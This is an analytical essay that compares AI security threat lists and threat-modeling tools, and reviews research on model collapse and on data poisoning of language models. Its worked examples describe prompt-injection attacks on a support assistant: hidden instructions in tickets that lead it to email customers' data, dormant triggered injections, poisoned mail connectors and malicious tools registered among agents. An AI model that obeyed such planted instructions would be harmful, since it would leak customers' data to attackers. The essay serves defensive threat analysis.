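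The overlap may also affect OWASP's ranking. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but on the incident record alone it would not have made the top ten. According to OWASP, teams defend so hard against injection that few successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but labelling could have the same effect. If the people classifying incidents label them by outcome, a leak that started with an injection counts as a leak. The labelling explanation fits misinformation, which is a consequence and ranked near the top of the incident record but near the bottom of the vote. It fits excessive agency less well, because that is a weakness and ranked high in both.

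Supporters of combined lists usually reply that practitioners need a single list. Most development teams have no time to compare BIML's catalogue with NIST's index, and they have to deal with the attack, the weakness and the consequence anyway. The three headings also lead to different work. For the email assistant, one programmer could screen incoming messages while another removes the plugin's power to send and a third keeps passwords out of the inbox. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in its first 48 hours, which shows demand for such a list but doesn't show that it made software safer.

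The reply is convincing when a team uses the list to look for problems, because finding the same problem twice wastes little effort. It is weaker when the team uses the list to set a budget, because the team then needs to know which entries are steps in the same attack, and that depends on how its own system works.

### From a general list to one system

STRIDE-AI, which Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani introduced in 2021, applies Microsoft's six STRIDE threat categories to machine learning. The analyst lists everything of value that the system uses or produces, such as the training data and the finished model, and works out how each asset could fail. The analyst then maps each failure to a threat through the security property it would violate. If somebody could change the training labels, for example, the data would lose their integrity, which STRIDE associates with tampering. The analyst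 has to do this mapping by hand, and Mauri and Damiani evaluated the method on a single case without involving users, as von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*.

Von der Assen and colleagues built ThreatFinderAI to automate much of this work. The user draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets. The software reads the assets from the drawing and looks up threats to them in ATLAS, in OWASP's AI Exchange (a larger guide to AI security) and in a catalogue from the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It then suggests controls, and the user decides which apply.

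In the main test of ThreatFinderAI, four experts drew up a threat model of a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it, and found 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then used the tool to analyse the same platform. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist who knew little about AI, had found all the relevant threats. The participants gave the tool an average score of about 62 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

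The pharmacist's result is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds, because the tool's database of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found. Participants had to recognise the right threats rather than come up with them. The study had no comparison group working from a printed list. Von der Assen and colleagues say that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but they do not report how many irrelevant ones each participant kept.

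They also used the tool at a Swiss legal advisory company that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. The tool identified the risk that customers' details would leak through the prompt or appear in the model's output. Its suggested countermeasures were to anonymise the details first and have someone review each letter. To assess the remaining risk, the team estimated how often each kind of loss might occur and what it would cost. For lost customers, they estimated up to five incidents in ten years, at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each.

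The software drew 100,000 random outcomes from these ranges and gave a middle figure of 1.82 million francs. This is hard to reconcile with the estimates, because even five incidents at an average of 300,000 francs would cost only 1.5 million. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Von der Assen and colleagues concede that nobody can prove such estimates correct, because data on AI risks is lacking. They think the figures can still help a company discuss whether a risk is acceptable, which is reasonable if everyone involved knows that the figures began as guesses.

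*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) later compared ThreatFinderAI with two other methods on a real company's system, which reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports for them. The results were checked against OWASP's 2025 list. Nine of the ten entries applied to the system, and ThreatFinderAI covered four of them: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, poisoning and unbounded consumption. None of the three methods found the other five, which were excessive agency, supply chain problems, improper output handling, misinformation and leakage of the system prompt.

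Most of the gaps are therefore weaknesses and consequences, even though the methods start from a drawing of the system. The drawings showed how data moved but had no symbols for outside software libraries, for example, so nothing in them prompted an analyst to ask about suppliers. The trial covered only one system, and nobody had established which faults it had, so a gap in a method's coverage doesn't prove that it missed an actual fault.

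Seven members of the company's development team rated ThreatFinderAI highest of the three methods. They had read a report on the results but had not used the methods themselves. They most wanted checklists, short training sessions and a connection to the system they already used to track their work.

### Letting a language model write the threat model

Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, proposed using a language model for the analysis. Their tool gives the model a diagram of the system, its documentation and relevant passages from STRIDE, ATLAS and OWASP's list, then has it write a threat model and checks the quality of the result. At that stage they had only tried ChatGPT-3.5 on the description of one simple application. Its response to their vague instructions was a question about which framework to use.

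Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) reported the next, much more informative test in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They ran ThreMoLIA, now using GPT-5, on two applications deliberately built with vulnerabilities for people to practise on. One was a cloud service with seven known vulnerabilities, and the other was a banking application with 63. Both ThreMoLIA and Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE, received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but no list of the vulnerabilities. An expert then judged which vulnerabilities each tool's threats covered. ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70, and Microsoft's tool covered 39.

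ThreMoLIA covered all ten vulnerabilities in the bank's AI customer support, while Microsoft's tool covered none. ThreMoLIA also covered 48 of the bank's 53 ordinary vulnerabilities, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool, so AI-specific knowledge does not fully explain its lead.

Some of ThreMoLIA's lead came from how Adamov and colleagues ran the test. Its best result on the bank merges two configurations that used additional documentation, whereas Microsoft's tool ran once. With only the diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the bank's 63 vulnerabilities and Microsoft's tool covered 35. GPT-5 may also have seen both applications in training, although the researchers changed their names. More seriously, the score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would get full marks. Adamov and colleagues, who developed ThreMoLIA, plan to report its precision separately.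 Even so, checking a tool against known vulnerabilities is a better test than asking developers whether they like its report.

### A small attack-defence tree

These methods list the threats to one system but don't show which threats belong to the same attack. An attack tree shows this by placing the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, broken down into steps. An attack-defence tree adds the controls that make particular steps harder.

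As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a fraudster wants the customer-service assistant from earlier to pay a refund that nobody owes:

- **Goal:** get the refund, by either route
  - **Route A:** both steps must succeed
    - hide instructions in a document that the assistant will read (chance 0.3)
    - get the assistant to obey them once it reads them (chance 0.5)
      - **Control:** train the model to resist such instructions, which halves this chance to 0.25
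  - **Route B:** sign in with an employee's stolen password and approve the refund (chance 0.1)

Without the control, Route A succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the two routes are independent, both fail with probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.235. The control lowers Route A's probability of success to 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, which lowers the probability that at least one route succeeds to 1 − 0.925 × 0.9, or about 0.168.

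The control halves the danger from Route A but removes less than a third of the total. Closing Route B completely, perhaps by requiring a second proof of identity from employees, would reduce the total slightly more, leaving a chance of 0.15. A team working only from a list of attacks on models would not have considered Route B.

The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of its inputs. Testers can measure how often an assistant obeys planted instructions, so the 0.5 could come from an experiment. But the measurement covers only the prompts they tried, and an attacker can choose better ones or keep trying. If an attacker makes five independent attempts, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.97. The 0.3 is harder to estimate because it depends on who wants the money and how hard they work for it. If its true value were between 0.1 and 0.6,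 the total without the control would be between 0.145 and 0.37.

The calculation also assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently. A skilled and determined fraudster is more likely to succeed by both routes, and a careless company may leave both open. Even if the individual chances are right, the total without the control could be anything from 0.15, if Route B works only when Route A does, to 0.25, if the two never both work.

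### Borrowing scores from known vulnerabilities

Nagaraja and Bahsi avoid guessing probabilities by using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Their example is a hospital assistant that answers patients' and clinicians' questions and can look up health records. They diagrammed the system, collected threats using STRIDE, ATLAS and OWASP's list, and built an attack tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them.

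For each step in a tree, they looked for a published vulnerability in other software that resembled it and borrowed its exploitability score. CVSS calculates this score as

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

where the four factors stand for how close the attacker must get (AV), how complicated the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). An attack that anyone can easily carry out over a network, without privileges or a user's help, scores 3.89.

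These scores are not probabilities, so Nagaraja and Bahsi do not multiply them. They take the highest score where an attacker can choose among several ways, and the lowest where every step is necessary. They add the damage only once, at the goal, instead of at each step. This answers the complaint about mixed lists, because the injection, the weak permissions and the leak become parts of one path with one consequence.

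On the prompt injection path, an attacker has five ways to control what reaches the model, including taking over a user's computer or stealing an access key. The easiest of these and the injection itself both score 3.89, so the path does too. The damage from altered medical advice adds 3.60, for a total of 7.5 after rounding up.

Nagaraja and Bahsi then compared defences. Measures that made all five ways in harder to use reduced the path's exploitability to 1.62, which by the same formula would bring the total to 5.3. Measures against the injection alone reduced exploitability to 2.22. Combining both sets of measures with human approval of important actions gave 1.62 again. Judging by the score alone, a hospital would therefore have no reason to pay for human approval, which Nagaraja and Bahsi put at the highest of their four cost levels. They still recommend it as a last resort for high-impact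 clinical actions, where the score leaves out its main benefit.

Nagaraja and Bahsi worked with a model of the assistant and did not attack a real one, so nobody knows whether the low-scoring paths are harder in practice. Many of the paths scored about 7.5 before any defences, so the scores give little help in deciding where to start. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to the scenarios they chose, which all have serious consequences and are mostly open to attack over a network. They also say that two paths with the same score can need quite different remedies. Because a path takes the lowest score among its steps, an attack with ten difficult steps rates the same as an attack with one.

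One of their rules can make a system look safer than it is. They assume that an attacker who got in with difficulty will also find the next step difficult, so they give that step the same complexity as most of the ways in. In a tie, they rate the step as difficult and call this conservative, but a cautious defender would rate it as easy. In their example, a system has two easy ways in and its owner makes one of them harder. The resulting tie lowers the injection's score from 2.84 to 1.62, although an attacker could still use the other way in as easily as before.

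## What each kind of list covers and leaves out

An attack tree contains only the threats that someone thought of, and the list an analyst uses influences which threats those are. The simplest way to compare what risk-based and attack-based lists cover is to apply both to the same system.

In this invented example, a company that sells heat pumps runs a support assistant on a language model rented from a supplier. When a customer emails a question, the assistant's software searches the company's manuals, internal documents and archive of past support tickets. It sends the most relevant passages to the model, along with the company's instructions and the customer's email. The model writes a reply, and the assistant sends it through a mail connector made by another firm. Closed tickets go into the archive with the assistant's replies attached. Before launch, the company tested the assistant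 on 300 old tickets.

### The assistant by component

McGraw and colleagues' nine components describe a system whose owner trains the model. For the heat pump company, four of the components exist twice. The supplier has raw data, dataset assembly, datasets and evaluation, which the company can't inspect. The company's equivalents are its manuals and tickets, the software that cuts them into searchable passages, the resulting collection and the 300 test tickets. The company doesn't train the model on any of these, but McGraw and colleagues point out that many risks to raw data and dataset assembly apply almost directly to a finished model's inputs.

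Under raw data, BIML asks whether sources are suitable and reliable. The company has left a manual for a discontinued pump in the collection, so the assistant quotes its pressure settings to owners of the new model. BIML also asks who has access to stored data, and why. The assistant can search every ticket while answering any customer, so it could include one customer's address in a reply to another. The looping entry applies to the archive, where a later search can return a wrong reply and mislead the assistant again.

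The evaluation entries draw attention to the test tickets, which all date from the summer, when few customers need heating, so a good score on them is weak evidence of performance in January. At the inference stage, BIML's "user risk" applies because customers' questions go to the supplier. Overconfidence, one of the whole-system risks, applies to the staff who review replies, who have stopped reading them because nearly all are right.

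### The assistant by tactic

The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS (2026) has 16 tactics, and an analyst can ask what an attacker would do at each one. For reconnaissance, the attacker could write to the support address and check the reply for signs that an AI agent is managing the inbox. To get in, the attacker could hide instructions in a support request. The maker of the mail connector could also get in by publishing a harmless version, waiting until enough companies have installed it, and then releasing a malicious one. MITRE cites a real case of a poisoned connector that stole users' private data.

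Once inside, the attacker could look for the key to the company's mail account in the assistant's configuration file. Collection and exfiltration need only the assistant's normal functions, since it can search the tickets and email the results. The attacker could then move to other systems. For example, if the company registered its parcel carrier account under the support address, whoever controls the mailbox can request a new password and read the reply.

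The table compares the two analyses.

| Finding | BIML entry | ATLAS entry | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a ticket make the assistant email customers' details to a stranger | API encoding | Indirect prompt injection | Both |
| A reply contains another customer's address | Storage | LLM data leakage | Both |
| The supplier's training text contains poison | Poisoning | Training data poisoning | Both |
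| A wrong reply enters the archive and the assistant repeats it | Looping | None | Risk list only |
| The assistant quotes an outdated manual | Trustworthiness | None | Risk list only |
| All the test tickets come from the summer | Bad evaluation data | None | Risk list only |
| Staff stop reading the replies | Overconfidence | None | Risk list only |
| The supplier can see what customers ask | User risk | None | Risk list only |
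| A stranger checks whether an AI answers the support address | None | Active scanning | Attack list only |
| An intruder copies the mail account's key | None | Credentials from AI agent configuration | Attack list only |
| An update to the connector secretly copies outgoing mail | None | Compromise of an AI agent tool | Attack list only |
| An intruder uses the mailbox to take over other accounts | None | Lateral movement | Attack list only |

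The example exists to bring out the differences, so its counts do not measure how much the lists overlap in practice.

### Why the findings differ

ATLAS has no entry for five of the findings because they don't involve an attack. An attacker could still exploit some of the same weaknesses, for example by planting a false answer in a ticket for the assistant to find and repeat. This is close to a technique that ATLAS calls retrieval content crafting. An analyst who started from that technique would check the archive, but might only screen customers' messages for malicious text, which would leave the assistant's own mistakes and the old manual in the archive.

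The ATLAS technique closest to the summer test tickets is "verify attack", in which the attacker tests whether an attack works. It doesn't cover the company's own tests. ATLAS covers tired reviewers only when an attacker has worn them out by flooding an agent with trivial actions that need human approval. Staff can also become less careful because the assistant is usually right, which has the same effect on security but involves no attacker. The supplier is a business partner and may be acting within its contract, so a lawyer is more likely than a security tester to have a remedy.

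Findings are missing from BIML's list for more varied reasons. A stranger's test email does no damage and exposes no fault that the company could repair. It matters only as a step towards something else, and BIML's list does not arrange its entries in sequences. The stolen key is an ordinary computer security problem. McGraw and colleagues mention such problems in passing in their entry on hosted servers, as "the usual pile of computer security stuff", and mostly leave attacks on infrastructure out of their attack map.

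BIML warns about sabotaged models, and a careful analyst might extend that warning to a sabotaged connector. It is harder to extend BIML's warnings to the takeover of other accounts, because its diagram ends at the model's outputs and doesn't include the parcel carrier.

Even the findings that both lists share are less alike than the table suggests. BIML's entry on API encoding, which concerns the interfaces through which programs call each other, warns that "when data and API information are mixed, bad things happen in security". An analyst in 2020 might well not have read prompt injection into that sentence, though it is easy to do so now. ATLAS describes prompt injection in much more detail. BIML's question about access is more useful for the leaked address, because an analyst who asks it will also find the accidental leak that happens when an honest customer asks an ordinary question.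 Both lists identify the danger of poisoned training text, but neither gives a buyer a way to check for it.

These differences arise because the lists contain different kinds of things. A risk is a condition of the system that exists whether or not anybody exploits it, so bad data and bad tests fit naturally in a risk list. A technique is something a person does for a reason, usually before or after another step, so an attack list can cover an intruder's movement through machines that have little to do with the model. It can also include the intruder's aims. ATLAS separates financial harm, damage to reputation, harm to users and harm to society, and a company might guard the same mailbox differently depending on which of these it fears most.

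### Why 81 risks and 84 techniques can't be compared

BIML's 2024 list has 81 risks, and Vectra AI gives 84 techniques for the November 2025 version of ATLAS. The two numbers are close by coincidence. Counting that version's 56 sub-techniques as well would bring its total to 140. Two months earlier, according to MITRE, ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. The totals rose because MITRE wrote more entries, so the increase doesn't show that AI systems became more dangerous. Even organizations that write entries together may count them differently. Zenity puts its first set of agent techniques and sub-techniques at 14, while MITRE's update lists 15.

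Entries also differ in how much each one covers. ATLAS has a technique for crafting adversarial inputs, with five sub-techniques such as crafting them by hand or on a substitute model. BIML covers adversarial examples in two entries, but it has three for looping, where ATLAS has none. ATLAS has only one technique for stealing data "via traditional cyber means", and for details it refers readers to an entire tactic in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary networks. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, by MITRE's count. Copying them all into ATLAS would make it several times longer without adding anything new about AI.

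Cisco's December 2025 framework shows how arbitrary the number of entries in a taxonomy can be. It has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Of the sub-techniques, 25 are types of harmful content, such as profanity and animal abuse, and all belong to one technique, while jailbreaking has five sub-techniques. Dividing profanity into mild and strong would raise the total to 113 without adding anything the framework doesn't already cover.

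### What a complete list would be

A list is complete in a useful sense if, for a stated kind of system, every way of failing has an entry specific enough for an engineer to act on. Requiring only that every incident fit somewhere is too weak, because a useless list with two entries, "attacks" and "everything else", would qualify. Whether a list meets the stricter definition depends on how specific the entries have to be, and people will disagree about that.

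Even a list that met the standard would not meet it for long. If BIML's 2020 list had been complete for systems that show their output to a person, it would have become incomplete for the heat pump company when somebody connected the model to a mailbox. Cisco notes that NIST describes its own terms and definitions as not exhaustive.

It is still possible to estimate how much an analysis has missed. Ecologists do this with animals they have not seen, and software inspectors have borrowed the method for undiscovered faults. Two teams examine the same system separately. If one finds a faults, the other finds b, and m faults appear in both sets, the estimated total is

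N = a × b / m

For example, if the teams find 20 and 15 faults, with 10 in common, the estimate is 30. Together they have found 25 different faults, so about five remain. The formula assumes that one team's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. A team using BIML's list and a team using ATLAS would look in different places, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Two teams using the same list would miss the same faults, which would make the estimate too low. In either case, the teams would also have to agree on when two findings are the same fault, so the problem of grain remains.

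### Two searches for gaps

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) looked for threats missing from ATLAS. They collected 93 threats: 26 from incidents recorded in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of harm involving AI) and 55 from research papers. The agents in the title are programs built on ChatGPT-4o, which the researchers used to read more than 300 papers and extract the attackers' methods, the weaknesses they used and the stage of development they targeted. The team also used data from 854 machine learning software repositories.

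Three of the threats that Foundjem and colleagues report as missing from ATLAS look more like new examples of techniques it already covers, unless every new method deserves its own entry. These are stealing models through commercial language model services, leaks of memorised training data, and jailbreaks that an attacker improves step by step using the model's own judgements about which of two options is better. ATLAS has had entries since 2021 for copying a model and extracting private training data by querying the model, and its current jailbreak entry covers automated searches for prompts. The claim is more plausible if it refers to ATLAS's case studies, since a catalogue can describe a technique without recording every use of it.

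The automated reading also needs checking. The paper gives GPT-2, a language model, as an example of a convolutional neural network, a type used mainly for images. If that mistake came from the programs, there may be others among the 93 threats.

The most frequent problems in the software repositories were denial of service, failure to check inputs properly and buffer overflows, all of which affect ordinary software too. A company that relied on BIML's list alone could miss most of them. ATLAS lists software suppliers as a way in for attackers, but the company would still need an ordinary vulnerability database to find the faults and somebody to install the updates.

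Hernan Huwyler, who teaches risk management at IE Law School, proposed a new taxonomy in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*. He checked whether recorded incidents would fit into it, rather than looking for gaps in ATLAS. The new taxonomy's nine domains are misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and theft of intellectual property. Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, as with the heat pump company's old manual. The domains contain 53 more specific threats, although one passage gives the number as 52.

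Huwyler classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and every one fit into one of the taxonomy's nine domains. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%), supply chain problems for seven (5%) and the other six domains for the remaining nine.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because misuse covers any unintended, unethical or malicious use of an AI system. It would be hard to invent an incident that fitted none of the nine domains. Huwyler does not report having a second person classify the same incidents, which would have shown whether the boundaries are clear. The paper also gives two conflicting date ranges for the incidents, 2019 to 2025 and May to November 2025, and one passage lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, which doesn't match the counts. A better test would fix the taxonomy first, then have two people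 separately assign later incidents to the 53 specific threats.

The counts still help in judging other lists. About a quarter of the incidents are unreliable outputs, which Huwyler defines as errors that happen without outside manipulation, so they would have no place in a list of attacks. BIML's list may also leave out much of the misuse, because BIML set out to secure machine learning systems, not to protect other people from them. A fraudster who makes a fake video of a company's director, for example, may be using a model that works perfectly. ATLAS now includes this kind of fraud under phishing. The sample covers only incidents that became public, so the percentages could be quite different inside companies. Huwyler suspects that biases and drift are rare in the sample because companies seldom disclose them.

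### Cisco's criticisms of ATLAS

Cisco judged ATLAS and several other frameworks on seven points, including harmful content, agents and supply chains, and gave its own framework a "yes" on all seven. This result was nearly inevitable, because Cisco sells security products and most of the seven points match the principles on which it had designed the framework. The individual criticisms are still worth checking against ATLAS's July 2026 release.

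| Criticism in December 2025 | In ATLAS by July 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No coverage of harmful content | Jailbreaks, and harm to users and society, but no catalogue of content types | Partly |
| No coverage of tools or groups of agents | Many techniques against an agent's tools, configuration and memory | Not for tools; more so for groups |
| No coverage of attacks using images, sound or video | Altered images, instructions hidden in media, cloned voices and fake video | Mostly not |
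| Only partial coverage of supply chains | Hardware, software, data, models, container registries and agent tools | Only weakly |
| No controls | Mitigations linked to techniques, but no rules for governance | Partly |
| Reliance on documented attacks | Attacks shown only in research, as well as real ones | Partly |

Some of these criticisms were too harsh even in December 2025. ATLAS had included altered images since 2021 and harm to society since 2023. Its September 2025 version had 26 mitigations and the first techniques from Zenity. Cisco acknowledges that the first release of its own framework does not cover controls comprehensively.

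Cisco's framework covers groups of agents more fully than ATLAS, which mostly describes attacks on a single agent and the things connected to it. Cisco has separate entries for a rogue agent joining a group, for one agent impersonating another that the rest trust, and for several agents cooperating on a jailbreak. In one of its examples, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's database tool but with higher priority, so other agents call the malicious one.

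The complaint about documented attacks is partly right, because MITRE has no grade for a scenario that nobody has tried. Somebody must have made a technique work, even if only in a laboratory, as with some ways of finding out whether a record was in the training data. Cisco wants a framework to anticipate untried scenarios, which would help a company planning a new kind of product. However, including them makes the list longer, and readers can't easily tell a likely attack from a guess.

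Cisco's framework would not cover everything in the heat pump example either. Its misinformation entry would cover the wrong pressure settings, but not the old manual that caused them. It has no entry for unrepresentative test tickets or for staff who trust the assistant too much. Cisco acknowledges that harmful output can occur without an attack, but it places hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, under an "objective", which it defines as an attacker's goal. Critics object to the same mixture of causes and consequences in OWASP's lists.

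### How well the lists have absorbed agents

BIML drew its diagrams in 2020 and 2024, before companies commonly gave models tools and lasting memory. In the 2020 diagram, information flows from data to a model to an output. The heat pump assistant's output may be a search, an email or a new entry in the archive, and the result can come back as input. The diagram has no component for tools or memory, so it doesn't prompt an analyst to ask what a tool is allowed to do or on whose behalf the assistant is using it.

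Several of the old entries still apply. BIML worried that users could gradually retrain online systems. The heat pump assistant's parameters never change, but its replies depend on an archive that does, so customers can influence its behaviour in much the same way. The company could periodically reset the archive, as BIML advises for online systems. It could also add tools and memory to the drawing and ask the usual questions about each, so BIML's method remains more useful than its list.

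MITRE has adapted more quickly. ATLAS's entry on the misuse of an agent's tools dates from October 2023, but most of its agent techniques are from September 2025 or later. MITRE added poisoned tools in January 2026, and in April it added attackers' collection of publicly accessible agent configuration files. In July it added tampering with the templates that assemble a model's prompt. An attacker can distribute an altered template inside a model file without changing the model's parameters.

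Some of these entries would change how the company protects its assistant. In a triggered injection, hidden text in a ticket could stay inactive in the archive until a customer asks for a refund, so testing the assistant on the day the ticket arrived would not detect it. MITRE also warns that an agent can start an application that is not among its tools by opening a specially made link, possibly without the usual request for the user's confirmation. A list of approved tools therefore does not reliably limit what an agent can do.

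MITRE now has a quick process for analysing new incidents (Cunningham and Dotter), so ATLAS will probably stay ahead of BIML on attacks against agents. ATLAS won't help with an agent that does damage without being attacked. If an assistant misreads one complaint and emails a recall notice to every customer, the company has much the same problem as if somebody had hijacked the assistant. ATLAS has no entry for that mistake, but BIML's 2020 list includes "error propagation", which covers wrong output that spreads unexpectedly through a larger system.

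## What evidence the entries rest on

McGraw and colleagues listed error propagation as a risk in 2020 without needing an example of it. MITRE adds a technique to ATLAS only after someone has made it work, at least in research. Expert judgement can warn people before anyone is harmed, but nothing forces the removal of a mistaken entry, and readers can't easily tell a serious danger from a passing thought. A recorded attack proves that the attack is possible, though perhaps too late for the first victims. Success in a laboratory is also a poor guide to how often anyone will try the attack elsewhere.

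Feedback loops and data poisoning are useful tests, because BIML listed both in 2020 and researchers have since run large experiments on them.

### Training a model on its own output

In 2020, McGraw and colleagues gave only one example of looping, the rumour about Google Translate. Their advice was better than this evidence. They told engineers to look for loops and warned that "loops may arise without your awareness" when a system's training data and output are both public, as they now are for suppliers of language models.

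The best-known experiment on such loops is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or word fragments) and had the model generate the next 64 tokens for each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated this for several generations. They ran each experiment five times.

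Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Later generations did worse, but how much worse is unclear. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", and a rise from 20 to 28 would not fit a starting value of 34. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph in an earlier version of the paper as levelling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the real data in every round, they found only minor damage.

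Both sides of recursive pollution, the loss of variety and the spread of errors, appeared here. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the loss of variety with a die. A fair die rolled ten times has about a 16% chance of never showing a 2. If no 2 appears, a new die weighted to match those ten rolls can never show a 2, and neither can any die copied from it. Rare things disappear first, because if something makes up less than one in a million documents, a sample of a million will on average contain less than one example of it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in the simplest version of this process, repeated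 indefinitely, only one outcome is left.

### Keeping the original data

Old web pages mostly stay up when new ones appear, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing training data with adding to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, then trained each successive model either on the previous model's output alone or on that output plus all the earlier data. Test error rose from round to round when the data were replaced, but stayed level or fell at every model size when the data accumulated. The larger size of the accumulated datasets does not fully explain this, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when trained on entirely model-generated datasets that grew at the same rate.

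GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so even the "real" data were artificial. The experiment shows the value of keeping the original dataset, whether people or models wrote it.

For a simple kind of model that fits a linear relationship, Gerstgrasser and colleagues could calculate the effect. With replacement, the error after n rounds is n times the first model's error. With accumulation, each round's contribution shrinks, and the multiple is

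1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error would be ten times the original with replacement and about 1.55 times with accumulation.

Image models did less well than language models. In a series of models trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Averages can hide such losses, which matter most to people who depend on the rare cases.

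In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues applied a stricter test by asking whether extra data still improve models as much as they should. They found mathematically that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), their result means that an artificial share of 0.1% can be enough to halt progress. This is consistent with the findings of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a series of models can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

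Much of the dispute over "model collapse" is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. Two groups even disagreed about the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse, while the other took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that, on the simplest theory, losing every outcome but one would take trillions of generations with a dataset the size of the web. They don't expect a catastrophe, but they expect models to lose rare material, at a rate nobody knows. Two of them, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, had also worked on the accumulation study, so their assessment is not independent.

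### How much of the web is now artificial

By 2025 researchers were testing larger models and more realistic mixtures of synthetic and ordinary text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The synthetic training data included web pages rephrased by another model and textbooks written from scratch by a model. When data was plentiful, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training on textbooks alone gave notably worse results than training on web text, and mixtures containing textbooks showed some of the patterns predicted by collapse theory. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it could not show losses that build up over generations.

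Studies disagree on whether larger models tolerate artificial text better. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated high shares of it less well. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that the safe share rises slowly with model size, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. The source of the text may matter more than the amount. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model draws only on stable sources. A supplier that scrapes the web usually can't check whether the models that produced its text meet this condition.

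The exposure is easier to measure. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for errors in their AI-text detector. They estimate that about 24% of the pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. The share was 27.5% among sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6% among the best connected, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. A supplier that favours well-connected sites would presumably collect less AI text.

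The 24% includes pages where a person used AI to tidy up a paragraph, and much of the text may be accurate. The figure measures how much artificial text a supplier could take in, but doesn't show how much harm that text does. BIML's warning has come partly true. Researchers have shown the mechanism in small models, and the amount of material that could trigger it is growing fast. But none of these studies identifies a released model that got worse because of polluted web text, and suppliers have kept releasing better ones. Fresh human writing may also be what prevents the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes an argument that keeping old data only delays collapse, and that each round of training may need new real data as well.

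### Why 250 documents matter more than a percentage

McGraw and colleagues told engineers assessing poisoning to work out what share of the training data an attacker could control. This advice rests on the plausible assumption that a few bad pages would have little effect among billions of good ones. Researchers who studied attacks made the same assumption and usually reported the poisoned share as a percentage.

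In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of its training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the amount of text suited to its size, about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

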